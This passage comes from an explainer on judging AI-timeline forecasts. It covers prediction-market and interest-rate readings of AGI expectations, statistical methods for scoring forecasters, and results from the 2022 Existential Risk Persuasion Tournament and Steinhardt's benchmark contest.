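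For AI, these results suggest that a low price on a distant milestone probably overstates its probability and a high price understates it, but they don't show by how much. The markets studied lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most, and most concerned sport or politics. The theory also fails at extreme prices, where people traded year-long contracts even though no one seeking a profit should have. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to use the price to send a message, and both motives seem plausible for a contract on AGI.

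### When the event changes what money is worth

The reply to Manski assumed that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. That assumption is reasonable for a football game but doubtful for AGI, which could make traders much richer or put them out of work.

Let w be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, someone who buys "yes" at price π gains 1 − π dollars, each worth w, with probability p, and loses π dollars with probability 1 − p. The trade breaks even at

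π = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If traders expect money to be worth half as much to them after AGI, because everything will be cheap or they will already be rich, then a contract on AGI will trade at about 18 cents even when they think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. A tester who read that price as an 18% probability would think traders were far more sceptical than they are.

The price can also overstate the probability. A trader who fears losing their income to AI may value a dollar twice as much if that happens, so a belief of 30% would give a price of 46 cents. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, applies this idea to the stock market. In its model, investors buy AI stocks partly as insurance against an AI boom that leaves them behind, so they pay more than the expected profits would justify. Nobody knows which effect is stronger among traders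 on Kalshi, so we can't simply correct the price. Survey forecasts are easier to interpret in this respect because respondents have no payout to consider.

Human extinction is the limiting case. Nobody could collect after it, so w is 0 and the price of a "yes" share should be 0 whether traders think the risk is 0.1% or 50%. A price of 1 cent is therefore not evidence that the risk is low. Tournaments have the same problem, since no organiser would be left to award the points. The problem partly affects contracts on AGI too. If traders give AGI a 30% chance and think a third of those cases end in extinction before the payout, a "yes" share pays out in 20% of cases and a "no" share in 70%, so the price is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22 cents rather than 30.

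Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if two assets pay out on the same future date, extinction before then makes both worthless, so the ratio of their prices doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Detecting that risk requires a price for trading money now against money later, such as the interest rate on a loan.

### From interest rates to AI timelines

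Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the case for reading AI timelines from interest rates in a forum post, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They consider two kinds of transformative AI. Aligned AI, which does what people want, raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Unaligned AI causes human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People prefer steady consumption to feast and famine.
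2. If they expected aligned AI, they would expect to be much richer later, so they would save less and borrow more today.
3. If they expected unaligned AI, they would see less point in saving.
4. Either way, lenders would be scarcer and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high.
5. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low.

So either investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or the market is badly mispriced. If markets are good at collecting information, the first is more likely. Investors in government bonds have far more money at stake than anyone on Kalshi, which makes the interest rate attractive as a forecast backed by money.

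The textbook formula behind steps 2 to 4 is

real interest rate = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly risk of extinction, g the growth of consumption, and γ a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, no extinction risk and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. With 30% growth it is 31%.

Investors are unsure about AI, however, and the formula responds to probabilities in an uneven way. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 30% after the first 20. Averaging the value of a future dollar over the two cases gives these rates on a 30-year loan:

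| Chance investors give the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth barely changes the interest rate, because lenders care mostly about being repaid in the world where they still need the money. An AGI contract can be too cheap for the same reason. A 10% risk of extinction over the 30 years also adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the rate. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth by mid-century, but poor evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

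*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) drew a stronger conclusion than this supports. It cited real interest rates in May 2023 of 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years, and called the one-year rate completely incompatible with AGI in the next 20 years. But in the textbook formula, a one-year rate depends on growth in the coming year, so it would be low even if everyone expected AGI in 2040. Rates might still rise earlier if households compete for wealth in advance because the richest will control the most AI labour. Maresca (2025) models this competition in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* and finds that it raises interest rates substantially before the AI arrives.

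Economists have disputed whether growth and real rates move together, so Chow and colleagues tested the link. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. The earliest bond data are from 1985, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily, and none includes growth near 30%.

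They prefer interest rates to share prices because AI could move share prices in either direction. Faster growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, making those profits worth less today, and extinction would eliminate them.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes saving less attractive but not pointless, because a saved dollar, unlike one spent today, is enjoyed only if the saver survives. The model therefore already accounts for the reason some critics doubt that people who expect a catastrophe would stop saving, which is that savings are useful only to survivors, so a pessimist might as well plan for survival. It doesn't establish that ordinary investors behave this way, though Chow and colleagues cite research that links people's saving to their risk of death.

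Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) objects that owners of capital capture little of the gain from fundamental inventions (Gutenberg did not become a billionaire) and that real rates have fallen for centuries despite bursts of productivity. The first point weakens the argument that AI raises rates by making investment more profitable. It weakens the argument from saving less, because that argument requires people to expect higher consumption, regardless of who profits from AI.

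The argument depends on who expects that higher consumption, and this is its weakest point. A later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone shares in the boom. In its main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe how this can happen. If the gains go to people who own shares, the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more. People who can't tell whether AI will enrich or ruin them also have a reason to save. With this extra saving, low rates would be compatible with short timelines.

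### Bond yields and AI news

Event studies track bonds when AI news arrives to try to determine whether the news raises or lowers yields, the returns that bonds offer. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds at the time of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors reasoned as Chow and colleagues suppose, impressive releases should have raised yields.

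Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with movements around random dates in the same years. Within 15 trading days of a release, the falls were statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once (p = 0.039), but over 30 days they were not (p = 0.13). They also sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus date for general AI moved. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and were not significant around the 13 where it moved further away.

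Investors therefore seem to react to AI progress, but it's hard to say what they conclude from it. In a simple model like that of Chow and colleagues, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to about 1.5 points, a strange response to good news about a productive technology. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including that rich households may be saving their AI gains in bonds, or that investors may think AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

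The result also depends on which AI releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models whose weights anyone can download and found that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction after those releases. The combined effect of all AI releases may therefore be smaller than the first study implies.

Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote their first post, but this may not be because investors now expect short timelines. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates put it about 1 percentage point higher than in 2020. But in the three-day windows around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government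 deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss investors who changed their minds gradually between releases.

AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting it to transform the economy. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that spending on data centres is pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment offsets this for now. Officials at the US central bank disagree about the long-run direction of rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

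Bond yields are therefore a weak check on an expert's AI timeline. The stakes are enormous and the traders are well informed, but a bond has no resolution criteria for AGI. Any AGI date inferred from its yield depends on a model, and credible models disagree about whether short timelines should raise or lower the yield.

### Private bets

Two people who disagree about AI can also bet with each other. If neither deposits the stake, no money is tied up and the no-trade band disappears, but each has to trust the other to pay. Such a bet gives less information than a market price. A bet at even odds shows only that one person puts the chance above 50% and the other puts it below. If the stakes are small, they may be betting mostly for publicity.

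A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by then, so the bet favours Caplan if he puts the chance of the world ending below about 35%, and favours Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky puts it above that. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate doesn't need it.

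## Scoring both records and allowing for luck

Once a tester has probabilities from experts and from a prediction market or forecasting tournament for the same resolved questions, scoring them takes only simple arithmetic. Telling whether the difference in scores is more than luck is harder, as is excluding questions that favour one side.

### Pairing the scores

The direct test has five steps:

1. For each question, take both forecasts from the same day.
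2. Score each one against the outcome.
3. Subtract one score from the other.
4. Average these differences over all the questions.
5. Put a 95% interval around the average.

Here is an invented example with five questions, using Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Survey | Market | Outcome | Survey score | Market score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
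| 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 70% | No | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.24 |
| 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The market is ahead by 0.042 on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.19, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.085. With only five questions, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, rather than the 1.96 used for a large set. It runs from −0.19 to 0.28, so either side could be the better forecaster.

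*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing scores this way when comparing AI models on tests. Some questions are hard for everyone, and subtracting the scores on each question removes much of that shared difficulty. Treating the two columns of scores as unrelated samples would raise the standard error from 0.085 to 0.148.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) follows the same-day rule by comparing each forecast with the crowd's median at the time the forecaster made it. Averaging a market's price over the whole time a question is open would break the rule.

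If the two sides answered different questions, the tester can adjust for difficulty, as ForecastBench does. Its adjusted Brier score penalises mistakes less on hard questions and rewards success less on easy ones, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* This is a second-best option, since the result depends on how well the organisers estimate difficulty.

### Adding simple baselines

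The tester can't tell from the paired difference whether either forecaster is any good. To check, the tester can also score two mechanical forecasts in the same way, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the recent trend will continue.

Suppose the best AI score on a benchmark is 60%, up from 45% a year ago, and the question is whether it will pass 80% within another year. The no-change forecast is 60% and the trend forecast is 75%. To turn these into probabilities, the tester needs to know how far such forecasts have missed in the past. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of passing 80% is about 2% under no change and 31% under the trend. Both baselines must use only data available on the day of the forecasts.

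Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Individual participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat either of two such baselines, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. A low Brier score can be misleading without a baseline. If one event in ten happens, someone who always says 10% scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.10 has done worse than that.

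Some authors divide a forecaster's score by the baseline's to get a "skill score" that they can compare across sets of questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, argues that scores from different sets of events cannot be compared fairly, even after rescaling. It is safer to score the baseline on the same questions as the forecaster and subtract its score on each one.

### The cost of one confident miss

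The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. As a penalty, it is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both rules are proper, but they penalize confident mistakes very differently. The table shows the penalties under each rule when an event happens.

| Probability given to the event | Brier score (0 to 1) | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
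| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Superforecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, and it then solved one. Someone who had said 0.1% would have a Brier score only 0.10 worse than theirs, but a logarithmic penalty more than twice as large. Under the logarithmic score, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns users about this asymmetry.

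The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating people who thought a surprising event unlikely from people who thought it practically impossible. But it can let one question decide the whole comparison. In a set of forty questions, one event that happens after being given a 0.1% chance adds 0.17 to the average logarithmic penalty but only 0.025 to the average Brier score. Survey respondents also sometimes answer 0%, and the tester has to decide in advance how to handle those answers. If the event happens, the penalty is 4.6 when 0% is replaced with 1%, and 6.9 when it is replaced with 0.1%.

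The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it gives little weight to rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. They recommend reporting both scores along with calibration. A tester should also choose the main score before seeing the results, to avoid picking the one that gives the more interesting answer.

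### How many questions are enough

The number of questions needed depends on the standardised difference d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 7.85 / d²

independent questions. In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, the standardised difference between stated beliefs and market prices was 0.14. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 400 questions. With the 113 questions they had, the chance of detecting it was only about 32%, so their non-significant result is weak evidence that the two methods are equally accurate.

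Luck enters only where the forecasters disagree. If they give probabilities a and b to an event whose true chance is p, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show that the difference in their Brier scores has variance

4p(1 − p)(a − b)²

For a coin-flip question, the standard deviation therefore equals the gap between the two forecasts. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by 10 percentage points, the better one gains an average of 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.10. MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

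Larger disagreements take fewer questions to judge. By the same reasoning, reliably detecting a 10-point error takes about 785 coin-flip questions, compared with about 87 for a 30-point error. A tester with limited time can concentrate on questions where the survey and the market are far apart, provided they choose those questions before knowing the outcomes.

Small winning margins are weak evidence of skill in contests of ordinary size. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, ahead of a colleague who had copied bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, a lead of more than about 0.02 in such a contest probably reflects skill, so he concludes that his own win was probably luck.

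### AI questions share a cause

These sample sizes assume that questions are independent, but AI questions aren't. In a year when AI progresses quickly, models tend to pass more benchmarks, companies to earn more, and agents to complete longer tasks. A forecaster who expected fast progress then does well on all of these questions.

If the average correlation between the score differences on any two questions is ρ, then n questions are worth only

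n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, forty questions are worth about eight, and 400 are worth 9.8. No number of questions is worth more than 1/ρ, which is ten. To be worth 400 independent questions, a set would need an average correlation below 0.0025.

An example from Paleka and colleagues shows how this can mislead. A hidden coin determines whether a long series of visible coins lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. For AI, the hidden coin could stand for a fast or a slow year, and each heads for a milestone reached. An honest forecaster who doesn't know which kind of year it is says 50% for every milestone. Another assumes a fast year and says 67%, and a third assumes a slow year and says 33%. Their average logarithmic penalties per question are:

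| Forecast | Fast year | Slow year | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% every time | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% every time | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% every time | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but is never expected to win. With enough milestones, one of the other two forecasters nearly always comes first, and adding more from the same year makes this more certain. The correlation between any two milestones here is 1/9, so even thousands of them give no more information than nine independent questions.

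The relevant correlation is between the score differences, not the events, and a tester can reduce it by choosing the right questions. If the survey is more optimistic than the market on half the questions and less optimistic on the other half, a year of fast progress helps each about equally. Collecting new forecasts in several years also helps, because each year provides another sample of the pace of progress.

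Miller recommends grouping related questions and calculating a standard error that allows for the overlap. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. But the method needs many groups to work well. If every AI question from one year belongs in the same group, five years of forecasts provide only five groups.

### Questions that resolve early

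A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only as "yes". A tester who scores only the resolved questions before then is therefore counting only events that have already happened, which favours whoever predicted the fastest progress.

In a hypothetical test, two forecasters predict at the end of 2025 whether each of ten AI milestones will happen by the end of 2040. The first gives every milestone a 90% chance, and the second gives every one 50%. Two milestones happen by the end of 2030, and five in total by the end of 2040. If the tester scores only the two settled questions in 2030, the first forecaster gets 0.01 and the second gets 0.25. Once all ten have resolved, the first gets 0.41 and the second still gets 0.25, which reverses the ranking.

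The remedy is to work out the probability each forecaster's prediction implies for a single earlier date, then score all ten milestones at that date. If both forecasters thought a milestone that had not yet happened had the same chance of happening each year, a 90% chance in fifteen years implies 54% in the first five, and a 50% chance implies 21%. By the end of 2030, two milestones have happened and eight have not.

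| Questions scored | 90% forecaster | 50% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The two settled by 2030 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| All ten at the end of 2030, using the implied 54% and 21% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| All ten at the end of 2040 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) recommends that forecasters give a probability for each date. A tester then doesn't have to assume that the yearly chance is constant. The AI Impacts surveys come close, with three pairs of dates and probabilities from each respondent, while a single contract with a 2040 deadline gives only one.

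Lehmann also measured the bias in real data. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had deadlines after he collected the data in August 2024, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. A set of long-range AI questions would contain a much larger share of early resolutions, so the bias could be far greater. When no implied probabilities are available, he advises leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved. Metaculus makes this kind of correction in its public track record.

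Splitting a record into short and long horizons can bring the bias back. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against sorting questions by how long the event actually took, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's forecasts will then look too low for quick events and too high for slow ones. Sorting by the time from forecast to deadline avoids this.

For forecasts that give a full range of dates, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, describe a score that uses every date up to the cut-off. If F(s) is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by time s, the score is

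∫₀^τ (x(s) − F(s))² ds

where τ is the cut-off and x(s) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. This amounts to asking "has it happened yet?" at every moment up to the cut-off and adding up the Brier scores.

They tested it on simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster made the best possible use of the information, and another had the same information but predicted failures too early. When they scored only products that had failed within four months, the too-early forecaster did better, scoring 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). With the new score and a six-month cut-off, the better forecaster won by 0.232 to 0.275.

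Taggart and colleagues prove that a cut-off leaves no sound way to score a forecast of the expected (average) date, though testers can still score a median. They could therefore score Metaculus's median date for AGI before AGI arrives, but not Manifold's expected date. Even median scores are little help when the medians fall after the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2030, medians of 2035 and 2060 would get the same score, so the forecast probabilities of AGI by 2030 are more useful.

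### Choosing and resolving the questions

Choosing questions after the outcomes are known causes a similar bias. Someone who lists the best-known AI achievements of 2026 and checks who predicted them will reward anyone who tends to say "yes", because the list leaves out everything people expected AI to do that it didn't. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in questions researchers had generated from news articles. On one such set, a simple classifier with no information about the events answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, because the wording gave away the answers. A tester can avoid the problem by using every suitable question that a platform posted before a certain date.

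The tester's other choices can also produce a significant result by luck. If there is no real difference between the forecasters, the chance that at least one of ten independent analyses is significant at the 5% level is 40%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it is still best to settle the questions, dates, score and aggregate in advance.

Rulings on unclear outcomes can matter more than the forecasts. Suppose one of twenty questions is whether AI has "automated" some job, and the survey put the chance at 10% and the market at 80%. A ruling of "yes" moves the average difference in score by 0.039 in the market's favour, and a ruling of "no" moves it by 0.032 in the survey's favour. The gap between the two results, 0.07, is larger than many real differences in skill. Judges who haven't seen the forecasts should make such rulings, and the tester can report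 the result under both rulings.

Mistaken rulings also worsen the scores of forecasters who are justifiably confident. Paleka and colleagues analyse a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fraction η of the rulings are wrong. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities then gets a better logarithmic score by never forecasting below 2η / (1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that figure. If 2% of rulings are wrong, the limits are about 4% and 96%. The Brier score is less sensitive to such errors because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

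### One expert against a crowd

A market price or a Metaculus median combines many opinions, so comparing it with one person's prediction gives the crowd an advantage that has nothing to do with stakes. For the Brier score, the size of this advantage is exact:

average individual score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

If three researchers give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, their average score is 0.31 whether or not it happens, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of their answers. AI researchers disagree widely about timelines, so the typical respondent could score much worse than the survey's aggregate.

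A fair test compares aggregates with aggregates and individuals with individuals. Crowd size also affects accuracy, although each extra person helps less than the one before. To compare a survey of 1,580 researchers with a market that has 23 traders, a tester could repeatedly draw 23 respondents at random and score each group's average forecast.

The tester should compare a single public figure's record with the records of individual forecasters on a platform, not with the platform's median. The tester also has to allow for how many people made predictions. If 1,000 people guess the results of ten coin flips, about one of them will get all ten right, and that record will look like foresight to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999.

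## What tournaments and markets have shown about AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the closest thing to a direct test of AI experts against skilled forecasters. Both groups answered the same questions over the same months, and some of those questions have now resolved. Because both groups had a stake, the results compare subject knowledge with general forecasting skill but don't show what a stake adds. Other evidence comes from a smaller paid contest on AI benchmarks, a study of biosecurity experts and the records of the forecasting platforms.

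### Participants and rewards

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, divided into superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, has published conflicting sizes for the two groups. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are reversed, since the numbers of experts in each field add up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The tournament therefore had at most 32 AI specialists, and probably fewer by the end, because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

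The experts were also unrepresentative of AI researchers. They had volunteered for months of forecasting, and about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, says in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and the institute says the experts included well-published researchers from leading AI labs.

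The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000 a person, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and finally worked in teams that mixed the two. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

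Participants could earn money for accuracy on questions that would resolve fairly soon, for arguments that persuaded others, and for guessing what other participants would forecast. Paying people to guess each other's forecasts, known as reciprocal scoring, lets an organiser reward forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then, but it encourages accuracy only if people expect the others to be accurate. The AI benchmark questions didn't depend on it, because their results were available within three years.

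Superforecasters and experts may not have put in the same effort for the same rewards. Superforecasters were used to long contests, while the experts' high dropout rate suggests that many found this one hard to fit around their work. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups still disagreed about long-run threats after four months of discussion.

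### Similar accuracy overall

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

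Individual participants did not beat mechanical forecasts that assumed either no change or a continuation of the trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

The mechanical forecasts did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores can change quickly. The best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, rose from about 50% in mid-2022 to 69.6% a year later, so a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. The success of the no-change forecast across all 38 questions is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on AI questions alone.

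### Four results on AI

The groups also differed on AI, despite their similar overall scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
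|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts' forecasts were not especially bad. The benchmark figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, and outcomes with a 21% or 25% chance happen fairly often. The superforecasters gave three of the four results less than a 10% chance. If their forecasts had been well calibrated and the results independent, three or more such surprises would have happened only about 0.4% of the time.

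The ratio in the last column measures how strongly each result favours the experts. Someone who started with no preference between the two groups' forecasts would favour the experts' by 2.3 to 1 after seeing the MATH result. If the four results are independent pieces of evidence, the ratios multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That is odds of 65 to 1, or 98.5% confidence that the experts' probabilities were the better description of AI progress.

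However, the four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and this raised scores on all four tests. In mid-2023, for example, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training held the record on MATH. If we count the four results as a single surprise, we can reasonably measure its strength by the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. That gives odds of only about 2.8 to 1, or about 74% confidence.

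The truth probably lies between these figures. The Olympiad gold came two years after GPT-4's records and required long proofs, so it may be partly separate evidence. Two independent surprises of average strength would give odds of about 8 to 1. Those odds would be a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks in this tournament, but a weak basis for a general rule about experts and superforecasters.

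### Why the experts did better

The obvious explanation is that the experts knew more about AI, and the MATH question offers some support for this. In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%, around the time the first forecasts were due. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had already heard about Minerva. By the final stage in October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a good deal.

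The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. The tournament's climate questions allow a rough check:

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. People may choose a field because they believe in its prospects. If so, experts would tend to overestimate progress in slow fields and forecast well in fast ones. The climate and AI specialists were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI experts were simply optimists. But the more optimistic forecasts were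 more accurate in all four AI results, so separating knowledge from optimism would require AI questions on which progress turned out slower than expected.

Forecasts of AI training costs were also too low. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024, while experts, including specialists in risks other than AI, gave $60 million. Astral Codex Ten noted that a 2023 leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The experts' median was much closer, so the higher forecast was again the more accurate one.

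More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. A single question of this kind can provide strong evidence for the group that expected fast progress but only weak evidence for the other group, even if the other group is right. This question also depends on Bostrom's own judgement of what counts as AGI.

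### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Forecasters with money at stake had already underestimated AI before the tournament began. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would have on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payment was about $20 per person for each benchmark and year.

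These were the forecasts and results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tails of the forecasts, above the ranges to which forecasters had given a 90% chance. With four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more such ranges about 5% of the time. Luck played some part, because the MATH result, from Minerva, appeared on the day the question resolved, and the forecast would have looked much better if it had appeared a day later. But progress on the altered images was slower than forecasters expected.

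The contest's design may have contributed to the misses, since the payments were small and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. But progress also surprised forecasters who were better paid and used a tool without that limit. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

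*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the main results as of June 2023, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, were well within the ranges that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had forecast in July 2022. Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range, even though they had an extra month of information. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought possible just by combining two existing methods.

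The persuasion tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its 2024 forecasts by the yardstick test, with Metaculus's forecast of August 2023 as the standard. For each group, he took the score that it thought had only a 5% chance of being too low. Metaculus then gave these chances that the actual 2024 score would be higher still:

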